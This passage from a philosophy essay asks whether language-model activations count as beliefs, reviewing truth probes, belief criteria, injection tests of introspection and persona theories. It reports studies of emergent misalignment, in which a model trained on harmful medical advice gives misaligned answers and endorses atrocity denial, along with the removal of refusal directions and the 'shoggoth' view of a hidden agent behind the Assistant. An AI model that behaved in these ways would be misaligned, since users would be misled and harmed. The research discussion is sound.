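Westfall's proposal, Psychological Constructionism, keeps the idea that some states are the individual's own, but sorts states by the categories of everyday psychology. On this view, we would ask whether the aether activation matches one of those categories. It occurs when the model processes the sentence, even if a user wrote it, so the closest match might be finding a claim implausible as one reads it. If there is no close match, the activation isn't personal, however much it affects what the model does.

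This seems to imply, oddly, that an activation could become personal because people started talking differently. Suppose chatbot users began to speak of "truth readings" as casually as they now speak of moods. The activation might then correspond to an everyday kind, though nothing in the network had changed. Those who think our everyday categories help make us persons may accept this. But someone who wants to know whether a model is deceiving her will probably care more about what the activation does than about whether people have an ordinary word for it.

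Jurjako and Wilkinson (2025), in *The personal and the subpersonal*, set out three desiderata and offer a pragmatist proposal. Wilkinson's earlier *Levels and kinds of explanation* shows one way to develop a pragmatic approach, which is to treat explanations as answers to questions. Personal and subpersonal explanations answer different questions, so they don't compete directly. They can still conflict, because each question presupposes something. For example, "Who was to blame for the plane crash?" presupposes that somebody was to blame, and "What kind of weather caused it?" presupposes that weather caused it.

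The question "Why does the model think there is no aether?" similarly presupposes that the model thinks so, while "Which layers produce the aether activation?" does not. An answer to the second question could therefore make the first one inappropriate without answering it. If the activation responded only to old-fashioned wording, for example, it would give us no reason to suppose that the model had any view about the aether. On the pragmatic approach, our interests determine which question we ask, but not whether its presuppositions are true.

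### If there is no person

A sceptic can object that a chatbot is not a person, even in the thin sense of an individual cognitive system. Calling its activations subpersonal would then make no more sense than calling the cogs in a clock subpersonal.

One reason for scepticism comes from the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who argued in 2003 that psychological words "apply essentially to the whole living animal". They call it the mereological fallacy to say that a part, such as the brain, believes or decides. The aether activation fails their test both because it is a part and because the whole it belongs to is not alive.

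Wittgenstein, whose work inspired this objection, was slightly more permissive. In a passage Drayson quotes, he allows us to say also of something that behaves like a living human being that it sees or is conscious. Dennett, too, relies on likeness to defend applying such words to parts of the brain, a defence he repeated in a 2007 reply to Bennett and Hacker. He called it a surprising empirical fact that these parts do things strikingly like guessing and deciding.

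Stretching the words to cover a whole chatbot seems easier to defend than stretching them to cover part of a brain, since a chatbot can answer questions and withdraw its mistakes. Stretching them to cover the aether activation is harder to defend. Dennett wanted to apply the words to parts that do things, and a vector doesn't do anything that resembles judging. At most, some circuit judges that the sentence is false, and the vector is its verdict. Drayson adds that even if a psychological description can properly apply to a part, we still have to ask whether it explains anything. If "the circuit judges that the sentence is false" only means that the circuit produces a vector a probe can classify, the description doesn't help explain how the network works.

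In *Talking About Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2022, Shanahan warned against saying that a bare language model, taken as a whole, believes or knows things. He argued that when we ask it who first walked on the Moon, we are really asking which words are likely to come next. He thought that belief in the full sense requires being able to revise one's beliefs in light of evidence from the world, and that larger systems with access to the world might come closer to this.

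In 2023, he and two colleagues suggested treating a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can use everyday psychological words without taking them literally. In a 2024 note, he rejected the reductionist views that some readers had found in the first paper, explaining that he was concerned with how we use words, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later work, and not with metaphysics.

On this approach, we can say that the mock Darwin believes in the aether much as we say that Hamlet believes he has seen a ghost. This doesn't commit us to any matching state in the network. The aether activation also doesn't show that the character is insincere, just as an actor's opinion about ghosts doesn't show that Hamlet is lying. Whether there is also an actor with opinions of its own depends on what we take the whole system to be.

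Other versions of the distinction don't require a person. An abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'personal subpersonal distinction'* contrasts explanations of how an agent interacts with its environment with explanations of the physical or computational conditions that make this possible. According to the abstract, a complete account of any agent needs both, even if the agent is artificial or not rational. For this version to apply to a chatbot, the chatbot would have to be an agent but would not have to be a person.

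Dänzer's version requires even less, because a statement can be about something that doesn't exist, as statements about Pegasus are. "The model believes that the aether does not exist" can therefore be a personal-level statement even if there is no believer. The sceptic can use the distinction and say that all such statements about chatbots are false. The sceptic would have to argue for this, and facts about what chatbots do and how they work may be relevant.

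### From the part to the whole

Even if the distinction sorts only descriptions, a description of a part doesn't always apply to the whole. If a table leg has a scratch, so does the table, but a table with a round leg need not be round. Belief could work either way. A person may believe something because of the state of part of her brain, but a jury doesn't think the defendant guilty just because one juror does. Someone who infers from the aether activation that the model disbelieves in the aether has to explain why the model is more like the person than like the jury.

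The way developers use a network makes this harder. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that interpretability explains models, but we usually interact with systems built from them. Suppose a system runs a network twenty times and returns the most common answer. In eight of the runs, the network might register that a sentence is false and say so, while the system affirms the sentence because the other twelve runs did. A perfect account of one of those eight runs would not explain the system's answer. A feature may also only trigger a process elsewhere in the system, such as a web search, so the network need not contain the information the system relies on.

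The opposite inference, from what a model says to what its activations represent, also needs an argument. When the researchers trained the model to speak in character, the probe's score for falsehoods like the aether barely changed. Hearing the mock Darwin affirm the aether is therefore not enough to conclude that the model's activations represent it as real.

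## Do truth-tracking activations behave like beliefs?

Whether something like the aether activation is a belief depends partly on how the rest of the model can use it. On Stich's account, people can report their beliefs and combine almost any two of them in reasoning, but they mostly cannot do either with subdoxastic states. If activations are all subdoxastic, then, a truth-tracking state should have one narrow use, whereas if some activations are beliefs, at least a few such states should affect answers and arguments on many subjects. Researchers have begun to test these predictions.

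### Reading truth from a vector

Most of the tests use a linear probe. The researchers run a set of true and false sentences through the model and record the vector at the last token of each one, at a chosen layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average vector $\mu$ from each sentence's vector $h$. Their probe then estimates the probability that the sentence is true as

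$$p = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ is a list of weights as long as $h$. Training adjusts $w$ until $p$ is high for the true sentences and low for the false ones. Researchers call $w$ a truth direction, because the further a vector lies along it, the more confidently the probe classifies the sentence as true.

Suppose the vectors had only two entries, with $\mu = (1, 2)$ and $w = (2, -1)$. If "Paris is in France" produces the vector $(2, 1)$, then $h - \mu$ is $(1, -1)$. The weighted sum is $2 \times 1 + (-1) \times (-1) = 3$, which gives a probability of about 0.95. If "Paris is in Japan" produces $(0.5, 3)$, the sum is $-2$ and the probability is about 0.12.

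The probe will use any difference between the vectors that separates the two sets of sentences. If the true sentences were all shorter than the false ones, it could succeed by detecting length. So high accuracy shows that the vectors contain information that correlates with truth in those sentences, but not that the model believes the true ones.

### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

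- **Accuracy.** The readings are mostly correct on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** The readings are consistent with one another. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" scores high, "the dog is to the left of the cup" should too, and the negation should score low. The method should also work for combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
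- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" criterion comes closest to testing for the isolation Stich describes. In one of their examples, a model has to say whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false side. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the state has evidently combined with the aim of staying dry, which a stored rule of grammar could not do.

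The other criteria are less relevant to isolation. Two readings can be coherent because the same process produced both, even if neither leads to the other. Uniformity is partly about our convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement and accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense. Accuracy doesn't bear on isolation, since the grammatical rules in Stich's example are accurate even though they are isolated. None of the four criteria tests whether the model can report the state.

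Even a state that passes the umbrella test might support only a few kinds of inference, in which case it would not meet Stich's standard.

### The trouble with "not"

Early probes did well when judged only by accuracy. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on the activations for simple statements such as "Penguins can fly", and it classified most of the statements in their datasets correctly, but none of those statements were negated. When Levinstein and Herrmann added statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

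Collin Burns and colleagues had instead looked for a direction along which the scores were coherent, without telling the probe which sentences were true. This method also proved fragile when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased sentences with negations. Their explanation is that many things besides truth are roughly coherent, such as what most Westerners believe.

More recent work suggests that the failure on negations depends heavily on the layer. Poulis and colleagues measured how often a probe ranks a true sentence above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Llama 3.1 8B, they trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Between layers 4 and 10 the score was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always ranked the false sentence higher. A feature that registered only whether two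 place names go together would produce this result, because a true negated sentence pairs names that don't go together, such as "Paris" and "Australia". Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled the negated sentences well.

The same researchers also separated a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not" from one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variation, and the other about 10 percent. By layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the direction unaffected by negation explained more. A single pass can thus contain a state that merely resembles a judgement of truth and, some layers later, a much better candidate for one.

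The better candidate also has limits. Probes trained on simple facts generalised poorly to arithmetic with several operations and to statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. Some of this may not count against belief, since a person who hears a long sum has no view on the answer until she works it out. But on the five-city statements, a probe trained on statements of that kind scored 0.82, while one trained on two-city statements scored only 0.57. The activations did contain the information, but in a different direction, so this is a real failure of uniformity.

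Putting "Is the following correct?" before a sentence also changed the direction, and for simple facts the new direction was almost unrelated to the old one. If the direction is how the model believes things, asking for its opinion should not change it so much. A model may instead process a sentence differently when it has to judge it, as people do when they proofread.

Poulis and colleagues used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in the larger Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four. These probes worked on only some tests of the model's own honesty, but a probe trained on all the types and tests together did well on all of them. Chat training also made the direction for sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, less like the directions for other falsehoods,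 so a probe that recognises false statements about geography may miss false compliments.

### All four criteria together

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria to the running vector and to the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Moving the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what the models went on to do, which supports use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked consistently across subjects, as uniformity requires. The results for attention heads were especially encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

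Moderate coherence need not rule out belief, because people are not perfectly coherent either. The strength of the evidence for use depends on which behaviour changed. In an earlier test that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true or false and altered its activations before it answered. If the answer changes, the direction may represent the statement's truth, or it may just make the word "True" more likely. A test like the umbrella question is better because the model has to apply the information to something else.

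Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested use without a truth probe. They gave Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with misleading claims, such as that an encyclopedia says New York is the capital of France. Each model reasoned in writing, then gave a final answer. The researchers copied vectors from the reasoning into a separate pass, where the model continued a sentence beginning "Sure, I'll tell you about". If the continuation mentioned Paris, they counted the vector as encoding Paris.

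Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average this count over all layers and positions and call the result the dominance of a belief. The model's final answer tended to be the one that was more dominant during the reasoning. Strengthening the representation of a chosen answer made the model give that answer between 66.7 and 85.4 percent of the time.

The experiment is useful because it links activations to a conclusion the model reaches over many passes. But the researchers define a belief as any concept representation that emerges in response to the input, so their results can't show that these representations are beliefs. A model could represent "New York" strongly because it is rejecting the claim about New York. Averaging over the whole trace makes this less likely to mislead, but it still measures whether a concept is present, not whether the model accepts a proposition.

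### Playing a part and changing one's mind

The mock Darwin comes from a larger comparison by Sturgeon and colleagues, who wanted to know when training changes what a model treats as true and when it changes only what the model says. They compared several ways of getting a model to take on 15 historical characters. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns from 300 questions answered in character. In Open Character Training, a more intensive method, the model learns to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's outlook, then trains on descriptions of itself written in character.

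They compared these methods with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad material makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. After training on harmful medical advice, Llama 3.3 70B gave misaligned answers to 6 percent of open-ended prompts, compared with none before.

Besides the probe, the researchers used two tests of behaviour. In one, they placed a false claim in the model's own turn and then challenged it by writing that many experts disagree. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For the aether, such a question might be whether light could cross a space with nothing at all in it. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows:

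| Training | Shift in probe score | Defended the falsehood | Reasoned from the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on a character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The characters' falsehoods concern things people of the period believed. For emergent misalignment, the probe score comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse those responsible, while the behavioural tests covered 13 categories of statement, some of them neutral.

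The mock Darwin's commitment to the aether is weak on all three measures. Models with ordinary character training defended statements that were true both then and now 65 percent of the time, but defended the period's falsehoods only 14 percent of the time. They often withdrew a falsehood while staying in character, so the retraction wasn't just a lapse in the performance. Within each character, the probe score also helped to predict which falsehoods the model would defend. Models defended about 7 percent of falsehoods that scored one standard deviation below average and 27 percent of those that scored one standard deviation above. This correlation is modest and doesn't show that the activation causes the retraction, but it is some evidence that the state the probe reads isn't isolated from the rest of the model.

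The role-play wasn't entirely superficial either. The characters defended falsehoods that people in their period believed more often than comparable falsehoods that nobody then believed, which they defended only 0.5 percent of the time. They also reasoned from the period's falsehoods in about a third of cases. If a friend playing Darwin used the aether in a third of the relevant arguments, we might start to wonder whether she knew that it doesn't exist.

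Open Character Training is the hardest case to interpret. The model stands by the character's falsehoods and reasons from them about as reliably as a committed believer might, but the probe score has moved only a little. An interpretationist, who goes by behaviour, would be inclined to ascribe the beliefs, while a representationalist who trusted the probe would hesitate. The probe may be unreliable here, because the training also rotated the truth direction far from its original position. Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the probe to account for this, but they acknowledge that such probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

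In emergent misalignment, activations and behaviour change together, so this result looks most like a change of belief. The spread from medicine to history is weak evidence of Stich's inferential promiscuity, because harmful medical advice gives no reason to conclude that an atrocity didn't happen, and the model can hardly have inferred one from the other. The model also used the false claims in later reasoning 82 percent of the time, which is better evidence of integration. But the claim was already in the model's context, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the reasoning depended on the activation.

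### Truth within a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) got a different result with Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on the model's activations for right and wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. They included examples in which the user had declared "opposite day" and wanted false answers, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which answer the model was supposed to give.

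They then had the model process a conversation in which an AI system praises the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, the probe's scores on questions about chakras had reversed, with false answers rated more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78 percent to zero. Its representations of basic scientific facts hardly changed, and it still answered 95 percent of general factual questions correctly. In a scripted argument between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the scores moved back and forth depending on whose turn it was.

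This seems to conflict with the finding that role-play leaves the truth direction almost unchanged. The set-up may partly explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues told the model which character to play, whereas Lampinen and colleagues gave it a conversation in which "it" had already made the claims at issue. When the latter study used a science fiction story, which made the pretence obvious, the scores moved much less. Telling a model to play Darwin also makes the pretence obvious. But the two studies also used different models and probes, so this explanation is a conjecture.

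Lampinen and colleagues think their results fit role-play better than a change of belief. The scripted argument supports this reading, since people don't change their minds about consciousness every time someone else speaks. But if the activation follows the speaker, it probably doesn't represent what the model itself believes beneath the role either. It may represent what counts as true from the point of view the model is currently continuing.

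### Anna's cup

Models often have to keep track of different points of view. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for the part of the computation that keeps a character's belief separate from reality. They gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." After this text, a capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

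Steele and colleagues looked for a small set of directions in the activations that controls the answer. They copied the component along those directions from a run where the answer was "red" into one where it was "blue", and the answer changed to "red". Directions found with questions about Anna's belief changed the answer about the real cup nearly as effectively, with 87 to 95 percent of their full effect in three base models. They call this shared component a value slot. It holds a colour but doesn't determine whether the colour is what Anna believes or what is actually the case.

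A component at the end of the question, which the researchers call a router, determines that choice. They took this component from the last token of a text about someone's belief about another object of a different colour, and inserted it into a question about the cup. The model switched to the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never gave the colour from the other text. A separate router selects the real colour. When the researchers removed the belief router from an otherwise normal run of OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about Anna's belief fell from 96 percent to zero, while removing a random component of the same size made almost no difference.

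Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of these states is a belief. But their experiment shows that a state can carry accurate information and control an answer without being the model's own belief. The state for "blue" controls what the model writes about the cup, although the belief that the cup is blue is Anna's. A test of use must show that the model relies on the state as something it takes to be true itself, rather than as part of its account of someone else's mind.

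The router for reality doesn't establish what the model believes either. "Reality" here is whatever the text states after the words "in reality". A person who reads the same two sentences knows what is true in the story, but doesn't come to believe that a red cup exists. Isolating the model's own view would require a third option that separates what holds in the text from what the model accepts about the world.

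In Fodor's theory, whether a farmer believes something or merely wants it depends on his relation to a single representation. The results partly resemble this, since a shared value is paired with a separate router. But the routers select between two descriptions of the cup in the text, whereas Fodor's relations distinguish two attitudes of the thinker.

The experiment also shows that a probe can easily find information in a vector that the model doesn't use for the task. In one model, a probe at the colour word distinguished perfectly between words from the clause about Anna and words from the clause about reality, but the directions that controlled the answer at that position didn't separate the two. These results come from models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on a small set of simple texts.

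### Can a model report its own states?

A model seems to pass Stich's test of access whenever it affirms a sentence that its activations represent as true, as it constantly does with familiar facts. But, as with the sum that ends in 5, the answer may reflect a new state rather than the one researchers wanted to ask about.

One way to avoid this problem is to put a known state into the model and ask about it. Lindsey did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published in 2025). He made a vector for a word such as "bread" by recording the activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added the vector partway through the layers, and asked whether it noticed anything. The model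 succeeded only if it said it detected a thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, which counts against the possibility that it often claimed to notice things and was sometimes right by luck. It also reported the thought before writing about bread, so it could not have inferred from its own text that something was making it think of bread.

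Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. The injection didn't increase the number of affirmative answers to unrelated questions, which counts against the explanation that it just made the model more likely to say yes. He then tested whether the model was claiming to detect a thought only so that it could talk about the injected concept. He told it that it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and it still reported the injection in 18 percent of trials. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

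In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the reply denied detecting any thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. The injected state influenced the reply but the model didn't report it, as one would expect of a subdoxastic state. In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked, the model usually described the word as an accident. When he had also injected the concept of bread into the earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answers evidently depended on its earlier states, though in this case those states led to a false report of what it had meant to write.

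Later experiments found the ability in open models too. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while the software was building the cache for the first turn, so any later detection had to depend on the stored keys and values. The model did show signs of detection, some of them only in the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that results in open models depended heavily on the prompt's wording, but that some evidence of introspection remained after further controls.

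*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that detecting an injected concept and identifying it depend on largely different parts of the network in Gemma 3 27B. Features soon after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress other features that would otherwise produce the answer "No". Identifying the concept depends mainly on later layers. In one setting, the model detected an injection 10.8 percent of the time, but both detected and identified it only 4.6 percent of the time. A person with this kind of access would often know that something was on her mind without being able to say what.

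The ability also depends on training. Before assistant training, Gemma's outputs reported detecting a thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not one was present. In the OLMo models, real detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Some of what assistants learn seems to reduce detection. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and its rate of false reports from zero to 7.3 percent.

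Stich allows that a person can have unconscious beliefs that are blocked from awareness. A model that has learned to deny having thoughts might be in a similar position, so its failure to report a state is weaker evidence that the state is isolated than it seems. But the comparison helps only if the state would otherwise qualify as a belief, and an injected concept of bread isn't a belief about bread.

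Introspection is also more than Stich requires. Hornsby's bus passenger must be able to say where the bus goes, but she need not report noticing a belief about it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues come slightly closer to testing reports of belief. They showed models examples labelled with the relative dominance of two possible answers, then asked them to predict the label for a new case. The models often scored well above chance. This suggests that they are somewhat sensitive to which answer is dominant internally, though a model could have that sensitivity without being able to say, unprompted, what it believes.

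### Which marks of belief the models show

Accuracy is well supported for simple facts, at least in the middle and later layers of Llama 3.1 8B and in Llama 3.3 70B. Uniformity depends on the range of subjects and on how the probe is trained. Probes for simple facts don't extend to counting in the 8B model, but varied training gives a direction that works widely in the 70B model. Mendozza and Søgaard's moderate result is the best overall evidence on coherence. The reversals in Gemma 3 27B suggest that a model's readings on a topic can be consistent with each other at one moment and contradict those earlier readings a few turns later.

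There is good evidence that models use some of these states. Steering them changes what the models do, and changing the dominant answer in Llama 3 70B or Gemma 3 27B usually changes the conclusion. These results are enough to reject the idea that activations in general are as isolated as Stich's rules of grammar, but they don't show that a truth-tracking state can enter into almost any inference, or that it represents the system's own view rather than a character's.

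Models have much better access to facts than to their own states. They can usually affirm a familiar fact when asked, but Claude Opus 4.1 identified a concept researchers had injected into its activations only about one time in five, and Gemma 3 27B did so less often unless researchers modified the model. The base models tested did not reliably detect injections.

The most useful missing experiment would be to change one truth-tracking state and test whether this affects conclusions with no standard connection to it. For example, researchers could give a model the sentence "if Paris is in France, the meeting is on Tuesday", move its activation for "Paris is in France" towards the false side, and check whether it stops concluding that the meeting is on Tuesday. If this worked across many such arbitrary conditionals, the state would be much closer to what Stich meant by a belief.

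## Which system would hold the beliefs, and for how long?

Suppose a user mentions that her dog's name is Biscuit, and ten minutes later the chatbot suggests buying Biscuit a coat. If something here believes the dog's name is Biscuit, we need to say what it is. The same network is generating replies for thousands of other users at that moment, and none of those replies shows any sign of the belief.

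A state is subpersonal if it belongs to part of a system, so anyone who calls an activation subpersonal needs some idea of what the whole system is. Representationalists need one too, because a state is a belief only if it has the right role in a system that uses it. The candidate systems last anywhere from a fraction of a second to the lifetime of a model.

### Weights, conversations and characters

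The simplest candidate is the model, meaning its architecture and weights. Chalmers rejects it in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, for reasons that Beckmann and Butlin summarise. A model in this sense is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no one set of beliefs fits everything it does. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, because one reply may come from a server in New York and the next from one in Texas, and each server handles many conversations at once.

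Chalmers therefore identifies the thing we talk to by its conversation, not its hardware. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains this with his example of the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Many machines around the world implement the cart, but a customer who puts a book in it will find the book there later, and we still call it one cart. An instance, the model as it runs on one conversation, can be a single thing in the same way. The instance seems the natural holder of the belief in the Biscuit case, since it lasts about as long as the information does.

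Some services switch models mid-conversation, for example from a quick model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers thinks we keep talking to the same thing, a "thread" of instances that each take over the conversation from the last. Beckmann and Butlin think the switch replaces one mind with another. The new model cannot use the old one's keys and values, so it has to process the transcript from the beginning. If the switch came just after Claude had written "His hunger", the plan to end the line with "rabbit" would be lost, and the new model might finish with "habit" instead. The new model would still have the dog's name, because it is in the text. The dispute therefore matters most for judgements that the old model had formed but not written down.

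Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, doubts that there are threads, except perhaps one token at a time. If two models took turns writing tokens, Congdon expects the text would still make sense, but did not test this for the essay. An interpretationist could then ascribe one set of beliefs to the pair, since their joint behaviour would be intelligible. A representationalist would have more trouble doing so, because neither network could use the other's internal states.

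A chatbot can also change character during a conversation, and some people think the character holds the beliefs. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, from real people to fictional robots, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They consider it questionable to ascribe beliefs to the network but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, much as we ascribe beliefs to characters in a story.

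They leave open whether anything else in the system has aims of its own. On what they call the operating system view, the network is a neutral engine that runs the Assistant. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network is an alien agent that only plays the Assistant. On the router view, which lies in between, a simple mechanism picks whichever character serves some end, such as keeping the user engaged.

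In one experiment, Marks and colleagues looked for the Assistant's preferences outside the Assistant's own turns. They wrote the start of a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a problem about dice if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it came up tails, then had the model continue the message. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Before its assistant training, the network typically showed no such bias across many variants. So something like the Assistant's preferences influenced the text even when the model was writing the user's words. Marks and colleagues don't think that observations like this one decide between the three views.

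The persona selection model also complicates the claim that a reasoning trace is the system's own thinking. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether the network treats a trace as the Assistant's thoughts or as scratch work that helps it predict what the Assistant will say. If it is scratch work, the trace would resemble a novelist's notes about a character, and could be the larger system's reasoning without being the Assistant's.

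Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word "persona" for a stable profile of dispositions that a model returns to. They draw on work by Christina Lu and colleagues, who had three open models answer questions as 275 characters. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions in the activations accounted for 70 percent of the variation between characters. The main direction in all three models ran from assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. When Qwen 3 32B was pressed about its own experience in a long conversation, its activations drifted away from the assistant end and it began to claim that it was conscious.

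Beckmann and Butlin then edited the cache of such a conversation. At the positions of the model's own earlier words, they moved the stored keys and values towards the assistant end. Before the edit, the model answered "who are you?" by calling itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. Afterwards it called itself a language model every time. The experiment is small, but it suggests that a character persists partly through the cache.

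This leads them to two further candidates. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the stretch of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a change of persona ends one mind and begins another. On the model-persona view, a mind consists of the mechanisms that produce a persona, and the same mind is present wherever that persona appears.

Beliefs like the one about Biscuit are awkward for both views. If the chatbot changed halfway through the conversation from an assistant into a character that claimed to be conscious, it would still know the dog's name, so a new mind would start with another's memories. The model-persona view has trouble when two users tell the same persona contradictory things about a recent event, because one mind would then believe both. Beckmann and Butlin answer that a mind with many branches can have different beliefs on different branches, as a person can at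 different times. That may be right, but we would then have to mention the branch to say what the mind believes. It is simpler to attribute beliefs about a particular dog or event to the instance. Values such as helpfulness, which recur across conversations, fit the persona better.

Beckmann and Butlin also deny that there is a Darwin persona. They take Darwin to be a shallow role on top of a deeper persona, which would explain why the mock Darwin so often gave up the aether when challenged. On that reading, any disbelief in the aether belongs to the assistant that plays him.

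### What an interpreter needs

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's interpretationism offers a way to choose between the candidates. They hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Beckmann and Butlin explain that a good interpretation should also cover a wide range of behaviour, stay simple enough to use and avoid dividing systems too finely. Goldstein and Lederman apply the test to instances, and suggest that each instance tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursues whatever goals its prompt gives it.

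A single forward pass gives an interpreter very little evidence of what a system believes. Suppose that after the question "Does the aether exist?" a pass assigns "No" a probability of 90 percent. The system might think that there is no aether and want to tell the truth. It might also think that there is one and want to mislead the user, or have no view about physics and want to sound modern. To choose between these interpretations, we would look at how it continues, whether it keeps to its answer when challenged, and what it does when something depends on the answer, all of which takes many more passes. We could also ask what the network would have done with other prompts, but this would tell us about the model rather than the pass, because a pass happens only once and with one input.

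Birch's view is almost the reverse. Keeling and Street (2026) say in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that he allows that single passes could have momentary mental states but denies that anything with a mind lasts through the conversation. Representationalists can take momentary mental states more seriously than interpretationists can, since a state with the right content might well exist during one pass. But a belief's role includes its effects on later reasoning and action, most of which come after the pass.

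Birch grants that each step could rebuild beliefs that suit the conversation so far. He objects that the network's states at one step do little to determine its states at the next, partly because a program draws the tokens at random. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies with the example of a person who lists five things she might do, gives each a probability, and does whichever one a random draw selects. If the draw selects a walk, we don't conclude that someone else wrote the list.

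Keeling and Street place the believer in the conversation. They think a character emerges as the user and the model each predict what the other will do. The character has beliefs if ascribing them lets us predict the exchange more efficiently than we could from the underlying computation. On this view, the number of models taking part doesn't matter. They compare this with two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game in which each friend speaks for a character. They argue that those characters have no minds, because we can explain the game more simply in terms of two players than in terms of two players and two characters.

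Keeling and Street think chatbot characters pass the test that the game characters fail, but the mock Darwin might fail it too. If an assistant pretending to be Darwin explains the frequent retractions better than a sincere Darwin would, the test gives us no reason to add Darwin as a second believer.

Chalmers avoids the question of what belief is by defining a "quasi-belief". In a passage that Congdon quotes, he says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. Interpretationists offer this as an account of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. He admits that a system needs little to have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, has some about the shape of the apartment.

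Congdon objects that a prompt telling a model to play a villain can reverse its quasi-beliefs at once, and that something so easily reversed is a prediction tied to one context rather than a psychological state. Whether this objection is fair depends on how much of a model's behaviour stays consistent when the prompt changes, which researchers can measure.

### One number for sixteen answers

An economist and a computer scientist have recently measured it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They used nine models and 500 cases in each of three domains:

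- **Medicine.** The model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this party game, some players secretly belong to the enemy side. The model reads part of a transcript, and the unknown fact is whether a certain player is a werewolf.
- **Social science.** The model reads about two conditions in an experiment, and the unknown fact is whether the average result was higher in the first.

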